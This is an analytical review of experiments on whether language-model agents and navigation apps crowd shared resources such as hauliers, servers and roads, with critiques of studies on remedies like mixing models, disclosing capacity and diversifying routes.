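Deployed agents are rarely in exactly the same situation, because their users have different destinations, budgets and order sizes. But when they are, they can get in each other's way. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo robotaxis that met at a narrow passage and hesitated because each was trying to give way. Giving way works well with human drivers, who tend to go ahead when another car lets them.

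A simple rule can keep copies of a model out of each other's way if the copies are numbered. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, tested this with a classic computer science puzzle in which five diners share five forks and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up the left fork at the same moment, nobody can eat. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari told even-numbered diners to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered diners the left, the copies never got stuck in 20 runs. Three rounds of messages before each move also solved the problem, but a single round barely helped.

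Agents need a rule that links their numbers or titles to what each should do. In the ball game, calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help at temperature 0, because the titles didn't determine which balls each copy should take. Yuan and colleagues then told the copies to work out a division of the balls from what both could see and to take the share that went with their title. In the full test at temperature 0.7, the success rate with this method was 99%, compared with 41% with ordinary reasoning and 73% when the copies tried to predict each other.

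A company can easily number its own robots or taxis. Numbering agents that belong to thousands of separate customers is harder, because the customers have no common list and may not know about each other. Taking turns can replace a list, since an agent that books second can see which places are taken. When the diners moved one at a time, Gemini 2.5 Flash never got stuck, but Claude Opus 4.5 still did in 60% of runs, mostly because the agents kept waiting.

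In another respect, the experiments make it easier for agents to choose differently than real work does, because the instructions mention the other player and reward different choices. A firm that asks an agent for a good haulier will probably do neither, so the picking treatment, where copies agreed 58% of the time, is the closer comparison. Real options also differ in price and quality, which gives good agents another reason to make the same choice.

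Even the lower agreement rate in the divergence treatment would matter on a large scale. The most popular option's share of choices is always at least as large as the agreement rate. If 1,000 copies choosing among ten hauliers agreed 27% of the time, the most popular haulier would receive at least 270 orders, compared with 100 if the copies spread out evenly. At 58% agreement, it would receive at least 580.

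## Does mixing different AI models prevent overload?

If copies of one model all pick the same haulier, their owners could use models from different companies instead. In the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, different models agreed less often than copies of one model. But hauliers differ in price and quality, so models from different companies may still all choose the one that offers the best value.

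### Fifty shippers and twenty hauliers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, tested this remedy in a simulated freight market. Fifty shippers (firms with goods to send) each have one load a day for thirty days, and twenty hauliers compete to carry the loads. Each shipper has a language-model agent that chooses its haulier. Ten agents put cost first, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten specialist expertise, while the last ten weigh everything evenly.

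An agent reads a list of hauliers with their prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialities, and ranks its top three. The platform offers the load to those three in order until one has room. If all three are full, the load isn't delivered. The shipper gains 1.2 minus the price for a delivered load and loses 0.3 for an undelivered one.

The hauliers together can carry 1.3 times the expected demand, so there is room for everyone if the shippers spread out. But the largest haulier in the example market can carry 70 tons a day, and the average load weighs 16 tons, so it fills up after about four loads. When every shipper used GPT-5.4 mini, the most popular haulier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, depending on the market. The maximum was 38, or 76%, when the platform replaced the live customer ratings with another quality score.

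The crowd didn't last. Hauliers adjust their prices daily by a tenth of the gap between demand and capacity, so one with three times as many requests as it can serve raises its price by 20%. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum by day 13, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Some shippers moved to cheap hauliers with no ratings yet, which gained customers and ratings within the month.

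This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the shippers' surplus, meaning the value of deliveries minus what they paid and the cost of failures.

Ezaki and colleagues argue that refusals by full hauliers spread shippers' requests across hauliers, while prices only affected how quickly this happened. They found that the favourite haulier ended up with about the same share when prices adjusted five times more slowly. This evidence is less convincing than it seems, because prices were still moving fast enough to drive shippers away. A haulier with 37 requests for average loads faces at least eight times the demand it can serve, so its price rises by about 15% overnight even at the slowest rate. Isolating the effect of refusals would require a run with fixed prices.

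### Three vendors with one favourite

In another version of the market, Ezaki and colleagues divided the shippers almost equally among GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They measured concentration as the share of first choices that went to the three most popular hauliers, with each day counting 5% less than the day after it. At the end of the month, this share averaged 41% with the mix and 46% when all the shippers used GPT. Random choice would have produced 18%.

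If mixing had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7.5% of the time. The figure rises to 23% after correcting for the four remedies the researchers tried. But with only five mixed runs, this is weak evidence that mixing does nothing. A rough calculation from the spread between runs suggests that the true effect could be anything from zero to a reduction of about ten percentage points.

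Much of that uncertainty comes from the experiment's design. Every mixed run used a newly drawn set of hauliers, and some markets have a more obvious favourite than others. When Ezaki and colleagues compared different kinds of quality score in the same markets, the choice of market accounted for 76% of the variation in final concentration. Giving the mixed and all-GPT shippers identical markets would have measured the effect of mixing much more precisely.

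The effect was probably small because the different vendors' models favoured the same haulier. In the market that the researchers examined most closely, all three models most often chose the cheapest of the established, highly reliable firms first. Mixing models then only averages the shares of orders they send to that firm. If three equal groups send 70%, 60% and 50% of their orders to the same haulier, it receives 60% of all orders. If each group had a different favourite, no haulier would receive much more than a quarter of all orders from the group that favoured it.

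The results for single vendors fit this explanation. With all twenty hauliers on the list, final concentration was 43% in the five GPT runs of that comparison and 51% for Gemini, while Claude stayed between 25% and 31% whatever the length of the list. The average weighted by each vendor's share of the shippers is 40% to 42%, and the mixed market ended at 41%. The results therefore show no sign of a benefit from variety itself, and a market in which every shipper used Claude was less concentrated than the mixed one.

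A mix of models can look good just because it contains one good model, so it is useful to compare the mix with the average of its models used alone. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) applies this test to a different problem, possible collusion between language models that set prices. Across all runs, the collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. A market with equal shares of four models was significantly less collusive than the average of the four single-model markets. But the choice of models mattered more than their number, and markets that contained Gemini settled at higher prices because Gemini opened high and stopped adjusting early.

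The freight experiment is also a weak test of broader diversity because all fifty agents worked from the same prompt template and saw the same kinds of information, whereas real firms have their own contracts, software and delivery requirements. Different aims did separate the shippers somewhat. In one run that the researchers followed to the end, shippers who put cost first paid an average of 0.50 in the last week and those who put reliability first paid 1.48, so the two groups were mostly using different hauliers.

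### When different models cancel out

Mixing should work better if models lean in opposite directions, and data from a later experiment can be used to check this. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send computing jobs to two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. A had been out of action, and the official status report still listed it as unavailable. In the main test, nine agents had one round left before their deadline, and they all learned at the same moment that A had just processed a job.

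The best result is eight completed jobs, for instance with seven agents at A and two at B. Groups of Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Luna sent nearly all their requests to A and completed about six jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 did the same, apart from a few refusals to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 68% of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs. Every group did worse than nine agents choosing independently at random with the best possible probability, who would complete 7.40 jobs on average.

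The researchers tested only single-model groups, but we can calculate what a mix of Gemini and Haiku would have done. For the table, we assume that each agent answers as it did in its single-model group, which is reasonable because the agents chose at the same time and couldn't see each other's choices.

| Gemini agents | Haiku agents | Average jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 6.7 |
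| 3 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 4.9 |

Three Gemini agents and six Haiku agents would complete 7.7 jobs, more than either model alone and more than nine identical agents using the best random rule. The six Haiku agents always go to A, which leaves much less to chance. A mix of Haiku, Sol and Luna would still complete only about six jobs, even though it contains models from two companies.

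An operator would have to know these leanings in advance, but they aren't stable. Ezaki and colleagues can't explain why Gemini preferred the smaller server, and they found that a given model's choices shifted between test dates even when the prompt was identical. For example, when Luna wasn't told that A was working, it sent 27% of its requests there on one date and 52% on another.

News may also push models from different companies in the same direction. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents choose between two identical roads every day. A trip takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 minutes if all of them take the same road. A daily message tells everyone which road was less crowded the day before. In some runs it also warns that many drivers are expected to switch to that road.

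With the tip alone, 54% of GPT-5.4 mini agents took the recommended road, and the typical trip lasted 64 minutes. When the warning was added, only 4% took it, and the typical trip lasted 95 minutes. The agents stayed on the crowded road because they expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on the crowded road and 3 on the other, any one of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching, yet the pattern held for 100 rounds.

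The warning also moved the other two vendors' agents away from the empty road. The share that took it fell from 26% to 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 24% to 13% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If an equal mix of all three kept responding this way, about 90% of the agents would still share one road, and trips would take at least 86 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test such a mix, so its agents might adapt to each other in ways this estimate misses.

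Giving different messages to copies of one model worked much better. In groups of 20 GPT agents, Ezaki and colleagues sent the warning to some and only the previous day's travel times to the rest.

| Agents with the warning | Average trip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 65 minutes |
| 10 | 69 minutes |
| 15 | 80 minutes |
| 20 | 95 minutes |

About 70% of agents given travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, while almost none of those given the warning did. When a quarter of the group receives the warning, a little over half of all agents take that road. The two messages create a crowd and an anticrowd that roughly balance, as in the minority game.

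Including people also shortened trips. In groups of 15 GPT agents and 5 people, the average trip took 71 minutes, compared with 96 for agents alone. Groups of 20 people given the same warning stayed close to an even split, with trips of about 62 minutes. The mix helped mainly because the people learned to exploit the agents' rigid behaviour, taking the road the agents avoided 91% of the time. Five people were too few to balance fifteen agents that nearly all took the other road, so the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' 80.

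Models from different vendors sometimes respond differently to the same information. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed agents on a circle and let them move after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents synchronised when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. When the pull towards the others was stronger, Claude agents synchronised with histograms but not with numerical summaries. A mix of the two might therefore resist synchronising under either format, though an operator could hardly have predicted this from knowing only which vendors supplied the models.

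### Do larger models crowd more?

Mori and Johnson, whose formula for correlated demand appears earlier, found that more capable models left less room for others, even though such models might be expected to understand the problem better. They had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit from a supply of one or two, as in a small version of the El Farol bar problem. The agents knew the capacity, the number of players and the demand in the last five to ten rounds. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point.

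With four agents and two units, smaller models overloaded the supply in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, overload would have occurred on average in 5 of every 16 rounds, or 31.25%. This baseline applies to both groups because they played the same game.

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads mainly to similar reasoning, which makes agents request at the same time. Similar reasoning can't fully explain the larger models' result. An overload requires at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means an average demand of at least 2.175 units, even if nobody requested anything in the remaining rounds. The agents must have asked for more than the supply on average, and making their choices less alike wouldn't have reduced that excess demand.

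The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Mori and Johnson sorted their 154 agents into three behavioural types, and 19 of the 20 agents in their four-agent runs with large models belonged to the type they call aggressive. On average, the 42 aggressive agents made a request during an overload in only 20.6% of rounds. But if four agents overload the supply in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must make a request during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. The 19 agents would then push the average for all 42 above 20.6%, even if the other 23 never made a request during an overload. Either the two results come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

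Besides model size, the 43 runs differed in capacity, the number of agents, how the researchers added randomness and the personalities they gave the agents. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six are now old, and the comparison doesn't test whether a mix of vendors does better than a single vendor.

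The agents' personalities had a large effect on overload. In runs with three large-model agents and one unit of supply, cautious agents overloaded the supply 25% of the time, close to the 25.9% expected if each agent requested the unit with probability one third. Agents told to believe that patterns repeat overloaded it 81% of the time, and optimists 89%. Contrarians, told to do the opposite of what they thought most people would do, overloaded it 70% of the time. Agents in an all-contrarian group may still make the same choice, since they may all oppose the same imagined majority.

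These runs also show that agents can score high on a measure of diversity and still overload the resource often. Mori and Johnson calculated an index from the correlations between the agents' choices. For three agents, it ranges from 1 (always alike) to 3 (unrelated). The index was between 2.88 and 2.98 for all four personalities, although their overload rates ranged from 25% to 89%. Three agents that each independently request 80% of the time would get the maximum score of 3 and still overload a single unit in about 90% of rounds.

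Newer experiments don't support the rule that more capable models crowd more. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, when models could see what was popular, those that didn't reason before answering strayed 2.4 to 3.2 times as far from their independent judgement as reasoning models did. In the two-road experiment, allowing GPT-5.4 mini to reason cut the average trip under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road when it reasoned, even without the warning, but not when it answered directly. Sol and Opus both reasoned in the server experiment and crowded onto server A.

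### How much room is there for each agent?

Whether variety prevents overload depends on the capacity-to-population ratio, which is the number of units available per agent. Suppose ten agents each request a unit half the time. They might all act alike, toss separate coins, or form two groups of five that always do the opposite of each other. Average demand is five units in all three cases. The last column shows agents that toss separate coins weighted to match the capacity, so each agent requests a unit 20% of the time when two units are available.

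| Capacity | All act alike | Separate fair coins | Two opposed groups | Coins matched to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 100% | 32% |
| 4 | 50% | 62% | 100% | 37% |
| 6 | 50% | 17% | 0% | 38% |
| 8 | 50% | 1% | 0% | 38% |

Splitting the ten agents into two opposed groups of five ends overload completely when capacity is six or more, but causes it in every round when capacity is four or less, because a group of five never fits. The change comes at a capacity of five, or half a unit per agent, where one group just fits. This threshold would be different with other groupings or a different average demand.

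When capacity is scarce, counting overloads without measuring their size makes variety look worse than it is. With a capacity of two, ten identical agents make eight requests too many in half the rounds, an average of four per round. The opposed groups make three too many in every round. As long as each agent requests equally often, agents that all act alike produce at least as much excess demand on average as any other arrangement. Variety therefore helps if the excess means that some loads wait until tomorrow, but it is harmful if any overload trips the fuse, because the opposed groups overload the system in every round.

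The matched coins perform best when units are scarce, but their average demand is set in advance. Comparing diverse, learning agents with these coins therefore tests both whether the agents find the right average demand and whether they spread out around it. To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers would have to compare diverse learners with a group of identical learners that has the same information and requests equally often. Otherwise, any benefit might come from the diverse group requesting less.

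Time matters as well as capacity. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues worked out how many jobs a group loses when everyone chooses A. If *n* jobs are waiting, A and B can process *a* and *b* jobs per round, and *h* rounds remain, the loss is

min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*).

The first term is the number of jobs the two servers together could finish before the deadline, and the second is the number A could finish alone. With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round left, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2 jobs. The loss is zero if only six jobs are waiting or if two rounds remain. Haiku's agents chose A every time in all of these settings, and their losses matched the formula exactly. The same uniform choice therefore lost two jobs in the first setting and none in the others.

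### Showing what is left

One remedy clearly worked in the freight market. When Ezaki and colleagues added each haulier's remaining capacity for the day to the list that shippers read, the top three hauliers' final share was 29%, compared with 46% without this information. Each of the five runs with the information was less concentrated than any of the ten runs without it. If the information made no difference, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 3,000.

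Disclosure prevented the pile-up. The Herfindahl index of first choices on the first day was 0.11, compared with 0.31 without disclosure. Hardly any loads went undelivered, and the shippers' surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The combined surplus of shippers and hauliers also rose, from 0.63 to 0.76, so the shippers' gain wasn't only a transfer from the hauliers. In the run examined, shippers that put reliability first also paid less, 1.09 instead of 1.48, because their favourites no longer became so expensive.

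Part of the explanation is probably that the capacity figures changed during the day. The platform handled the shippers one at a time, in random order, and updated the remaining capacity after each booking. The first shipper saw twenty empty hauliers, while the fiftieth saw which ones the other 49 had filled. If all fifty agents had read the same morning figures, they would have learned nothing about each other's plans.

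In the server experiment, all nine agents learned at the same moment that A was working, and most models then sent all of them there. Haiku chose A every time, whether or not it was told that nine agents were still waiting. For Luna, being told this raised the share choosing A in one version of the status report and lowered it in another.

Showing agents more of what others have already done can be worse than showing them nothing. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, play several games for 20 rounds, and varied how many of the others' past choices each copy could see. In the El Farol game, the group's results tended to get worse as the agents saw more. The agents avoided what they had seen others do, and when all of them avoid the previous crowd, they can easily form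 a new one. Showing them the remaining capacity is more useful because it describes the places that are still free.

A platform can also spread shippers across hauliers by showing them different options. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each GPT shipper a random ten of the twenty hauliers, final concentration was no higher than 31%, about as low as with capacity disclosure. With fifteen on each list, it was 40%. A haulier that appears on only half the lists can't be everyone's first choice. But a short list may leave out the haulier that suits a shipper best, and it doesn't show which hauliers are full. Shuffling the order of the full list had no clear effect, presumably because prices and ratings mattered more than position.

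Agents that choose at the same moment need some other difference. Ezaki and colleagues put a random number in each agent's prompt without explaining its purpose. In one version, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other, each received a different one. Both versions used the same set of prompts overall, so only the grouping changed.

| Model | Same number: requests to A | Different numbers: requests to A | Same number: jobs completed | Different numbers: jobs completed |
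|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 160 of 216 | 158 of 216 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 142 of 216 | 144 of 216 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Groups whose agents had different numbers completed roughly two more jobs, although the total number of requests to A hardly changed. When all nine Sol agents had the same number, whole groups moved to A or B together. When the numbers differed, agents with high numbers tended to choose B while the rest chose A. Copies of one model can therefore spread out about as well as a good mix of models if their prompts differ in some way.

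This doesn't work for every model. Haiku ignored the numbers and kept choosing A, Luna hardly responded to them, and Opus refused to answer a third of the requests that contained a number. Haiku did better when the researchers gave agents an explicit rule to use B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Haiku and Sol both always followed the rule and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because the numbers were random, so some groups had too few agents below the cut-off and others had too many.

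## Do navigation apps crowd the roads they are meant to clear?

Drivers have followed optimisers for years, so traffic is a good place to look for crowding outside the laboratory. In 2017 Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small New Jersey town with narrow, hilly streets. On some days residents couldn't get out of their driveways (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2024, *Navigation Apps and Urban Sustainability*), and the police closed dozens of streets to outsiders at rush hour.

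The highway drivers may have gained more than Leonia lost, so the town's trouble doesn't show that apps make traffic worse overall. Testing that would require comparing the same trips with and without apps, which is much easier in a simulation than in a real city.

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2026) simulated morning peak traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used SUMO, an open-source simulator that models each car individually and includes queues at traffic lights. They based the starting points and destinations on GPS records from private cars. For each trip, they requested a route from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three settings of TomTom (fastest, shortest and fuel-saving). The requests were for future dates, so the services relied on typical rather than live traffic.

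Cornacchia and colleagues varied the share of cars that followed a navigation service's advice from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. For the other cars, the simulator multiplied the travel time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5 and then picked the fastest route, to imitate drivers who know the city imperfectly. They ran every setting ten times, with different cars following the service each time.

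### Fewer roads, but often less pollution

Route diversity in this simulation is the number of road segments that at least one car uses. It fell in all three cities when everyone followed the same service. The ranges in the table cover the different services, and the first two columns of results compare full adoption with no adoption.

| City | Road segments in use | Emissions in light traffic | Adoption rate with the lowest emissions in heavy traffic |
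|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8% to 14.3% fewer | 2% to 5% lower | 70% to 80% |
| Milan | 3.8% to 6.9% fewer | 7% to 11% lower | 60% to 100% |
| Rome | 9.7% to 14.3% fewer | from 4% lower to 2% higher | 20% to 70% |

When few cars followed the app, diversity rose slightly, by at most about 1%. It fell below its starting level once somewhere between a quarter and a half of cars did.

As more drivers adopt a navigation app, the number of roads in use can rise a little at first and then drop faster and faster. It can rise because the first few users add any roads that only the app recommends. The later drop can be seen in an invented example with 1,000 cars, where each driver without the app has a 0.2% chance of using a back street that the app never recommends. The chance that at least one car uses that street is 86% if nobody has the app, 63% if half the drivers do, and 18% if nine tenths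 do.

The example also shows a weakness of the measure, which counts a street with one car the same as a street with a thousand. The number of street segments in use could fall by 14% because a few cars stopped using back streets, with hardly any effect on the main roads.

The emissions figures are better evidence of concentration. Highways and other high-capacity roads make up about 6% of the network. As adoption rose from zero to 100%, their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome. This increase is bad for people who live beside these roads, but the roads are built to carry a lot of traffic, so concentrating it there need not overload them.

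Navigation apps apparently didn't crowd the roads in Milan. Even in heavy traffic, Google Maps and the three TomTom settings cut emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption, although the cars used fewer roads. The cuts from Bing and Mapbox peaked at about 12%, at 70% and 60% adoption respectively, and both apps did less well at higher adoption.

In Rome, by contrast, four of the six services eventually pushed emissions in heavy traffic above the level without any app, by 9.1% for Bing, 4.6% for Mapbox, 2.2% for Google Maps and 0.5% for TomTom's fastest setting. At each service's best adoption rate, the average saving was only 3.3%. Cars burn more fuel on a route when it is crowded, so TomTom's fuel-saving setting followed much the same pattern as the others, though in Rome its results kept improving until 70% adoption.

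The difference between the cities seems to depend on how much room there was on the roads the services favoured. In Milan, the services moved cars to several major roads that had been lightly used. In Florence, they favoured an arterial road with moderate traffic, and the savings levelled off as it filled up. In Rome, they sent more cars to roads that were already busy. Cornacchia and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and three cities are too few to test it. But it fits the cases of the hauliers and servers, where the harm from a uniform choice also depended on spare capacity.

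The paper suggests that the benefits of most services vanish at an adoption rate between 60% and 80%. That range is a poor guide for any particular city, because four services in Rome did best at 40% adoption or less and four in Milan were still improving at 100%.

### Do the lost roads cause the lost savings?

Cornacchia and colleagues also compared changes in diversity with changes in emissions. For each ten-percentage-point increase in adoption, they calculated how many roads dropped out of use and how much carbon dioxide the city saved. The city tended to save less when more roads dropped out of use. The rank correlation was −0.96 in Florence, −0.88 in Milan and −0.90 in Rome (−1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite).

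These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because adoption drives both changes. As adoption rises, each new group of app users adds less to the savings and causes the loss of more roads. Anything else that rises steadily with adoption would probably correlate with the shrinking savings about as well.

An abstract model gives better evidence about the mechanism. Cornacchia and colleagues built a grid of ten by ten junctions with the same speed limit on every road. App users took the fastest route, while other drivers took random variants of it. When all the cars had the same origin and destination, they used fewer roads as adoption rose, but emissions kept falling. The researchers then added a second stream of cars at right angles to the first, so that the fastest routes crossed in the middle. With both streams, emissions fell at first as adoption rose, then levelled off. Larger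 and less regular grids gave the same pattern.

So using fewer roads isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when the concentrated streams of traffic meet at the same junctions. Even then, emissions in the grid stopped falling but didn't rise as they did in Rome, so the grid only partly reproduces the problem.

### Several apps with similar routes

Drivers in a real city don't all use the same app. Cornacchia and colleagues also simulated drivers who used different services and report results similar to those for a single service. This is probably because the services recommend similar routes. Routes from any two services overlapped by 68% to 97%, with an average of 76%. The services' routes overlapped with the simulator's own fastest routes by only 52% to 63%.

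If 1,000 drivers making the same trip split evenly between two apps whose routes share three quarters of their length, the shared stretch still carries all 1,000 cars and each separate stretch carries 500. Splitting drivers between apps then eases congestion only if the bottleneck is on a stretch where the routes differ, and routes tend to differ least where one bridge or ring road is clearly fastest.

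Overlap varied widely between trips. It averaged 48% for one sample trip in Milan and 13% for another, so different apps must suggest different roads on many journeys. The six services also come from only four companies, and three of them are TomTom settings that probably resemble each other. Waze and Apple Maps are missing because they had no public interface for route requests. Waze would have been especially useful to include because people often name it in complaints about side streets.

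### Is it best if only half the drivers follow an app?

*How routing strategies impact urban emissions* (Cornacchia, Mauro and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the same group, simulated 15,000 cars in Milan, with routes from TomTom and from the free map OpenStreetMap. Emissions were highest when either all cars or none followed an app, and lower when about half did.

In the newer Milan simulation, all three TomTom settings did best at full adoption, which was one of the two worst cases in the earlier simulation. The two simulations differ in their traffic and road data, among other things, and it isn't clear which difference matters. It would be rash to base a policy on the best adoption rate when it changed from half of drivers to all of them between two studies of the same city by the same group.

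The earlier work also found that more randomness in the cars' routes made trips shorter and emissions lower. *Navigation Apps and Urban Sustainability* takes this as a reason for apps to give drivers making the same trip different but almost equally good routes. That may well be right, but the simulation added the randomness to the cars that did not follow the app. It shows that app users benefit when other drivers choose their routes more randomly. Real drivers without an app may not vary their routes much, since many follow the signs to the main road.

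One other simulation supports partial adoption. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) finds that traffic improves when 30% to 60% of users follow dynamic routing, which responds to changing traffic. It models congestion as an infection that passes from road to road, and each jammed road spread congestion to the fewest others at 40% adoption.

Google's own simulation looks much more favourable. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) estimates that users in Salt Lake City saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. Among users whose route the app changed, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%. These are about twice the overall figures, so about half of all users must have been given the route they would have taken anyway.

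These savings are for users only, and the simulation covers one level of adoption during the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were quieter. They are consistent with the Italian results, where apps mostly helped in light traffic. The Google researchers expected the savings to grow as congestion returned, but in Rome it was in heavy traffic that some services did harm once enough people used them.

### Routing that spreads traffic on purpose

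An operator doesn't have to limit the number of users if it can give them different routes, but those routes may still use the same busy roads. In an example from Milan in *Popularity-based Alternative Routing* (Cornacchia, Lemma and Pappalardo, 2024), a method that looks for the most diverse set of short routes proposed three alternatives to the fastest one, which ran along very popular roads for 56% of their length. The paper's own method, Polaris, proposed three alternatives that used such roads for only 7.6% of their length.

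Polaris works in four steps:

1. It draws random trips across the city and finds the fastest route for each, assuming empty roads.
2. It gives every road a popularity score between 0 and 1, based on how many areas of the city supply most of its traffic.
3. It multiplies each road's travel time by one plus the score, so the most popular road counts as twice as slow and the least popular road is unchanged.
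4. It can then repeat the process with the new travel times, to anticipate which roads will become popular once drivers avoid the old favourites.

In simulations of the same three Italian cities, Polaris cut emissions by up to 23.57% compared with the best rival method. It did about as well as METIS, an earlier system that coordinates cars centrally, with much less information about traffic. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), METIS spread traffic more evenly than other methods and lowered emissions considerably.

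The 23.57% figure is the best case, and the researchers picked the best settings for each method in each city. They also left out commercial apps, whose advice reflects real rather than simulated traffic, so we can't conclude that Polaris would beat Google Maps by that much. Repeated scoring is the most original part of the method, but in Rome a single round worked best.

*An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) uses language models to coordinate cars in a simulated New York, and shows less traffic in the hotspots than when every car takes its shortest path. That baseline is easy to beat because shortest paths don't account for other cars. The best routes for individual drivers can differ from the best routes for the whole city, but an operator may not have to ask much of drivers. Çolak, Lima and González found in *Understanding congested travel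 in urban areas* that giving moderate weight to the common good already saved a significant amount of time.

All of these methods need alternative roads, and some cities have far more of them than others. Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*, measured this for 56 cities. For each trip, they generated up to ten routes and kept those that took at most 30% longer than the fastest. The score is

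number of routes × (1 − average overlap between them).

One 24-kilometre trip in Mumbai had six usable routes but scored only 2.18 because they overlapped so much, while a trip of the same length in Tokyo scored 9.

The researchers then compared the scores with real travel times from TomTom. Of the trips with a score near 0, 12.5% were among the most congested 5%, compared with 2.2% of trips with a score near 10. In ordinary traffic, the score made no difference. This evidence comes from real roads, but it is a correlation, and city centres, which have few alternative routes, also have many other reasons to be congested. The link still held among trips that relied equally on highways and other major roads.

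Lowering speed limits on the fastest roads could create more alternatives, because side roads become competitive when the highway is slower. In most of the cities, halving the limits on major roads raised the score the most, but in Mumbai no reduction helped. Slowing these roads also gives up some of the capacity that made full adoption work so well in Milan.

### Tests on real roads

Unlike real navigation apps, the simulated ones do not adjust to the jams they cause. At full adoption in the Italian simulations, every car follows advice based on typical traffic, even if the recommended road is already at a standstill. A live app would send later drivers elsewhere. Cornacchia and colleagues expect this feedback to worsen the concentration, so they think their results are probably an underestimate. It seems just as plausible that feedback would reduce concentration on roads that fill up slowly.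 Drivers who all react to the same news at once may also swing from one road to another, as the language-model agents did in the two-road experiments.

Live rerouting also hurt Leonia, where the apps moved cars off a highway and onto more streets. The simulations model typical mornings, which is why the apps favour highways in them. The shift in Leonia would have counted as greater route diversity, so a system designed to spread traffic could cause the same harm unless it accounts for how much traffic the side streets can handle.

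Cornacchia and colleagues doubt that experiments on real roads could settle such questions, because a company would see only its own users, no two days have the same traffic, and drivers would have to consent. Google has nevertheless run a large experiment, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), which changed Google Maps' routing in ten large US cities over six months. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 regularly congested road segments. On some days the app gave its usual advice, and on others it penalised these segments in its route calculations, so it preferred alternatives that took about as long and used similar types of road. Using similar types of road should have kept most of the diverted cars out of residential streets.

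The change altered the route of fewer than 2% of observed trips. Speeds on the chosen segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. In Atlanta, for instance, cars moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, each of which gained only a little traffic.

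A half-hour trip entirely on affected roads would be only about six seconds shorter. But everyone on those roads benefits, including people without the app, and Arora and Kreidieh estimate that this could save thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide per city each year. The gain was largest at peak times, which is encouraging because it means the alternative roads still had room when the main ones were full.

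This is Google's account of its own product, but the design is good. Switching the new routing on and off for the whole city avoids the problem of cars with and without it sharing the same roads. The experiment can't show how people would respond in the long run. If the highway stayed faster for months, some drivers who now avoid it might return and use up part of the gain.

The experiment also compares two versions of an app, without testing what happens when drivers use no app. It shows that Google's usual routing leaves too many cars on some congested roads, at least relative to nearby alternatives. Those roads might be just as congested, or worse, if nobody used an app.

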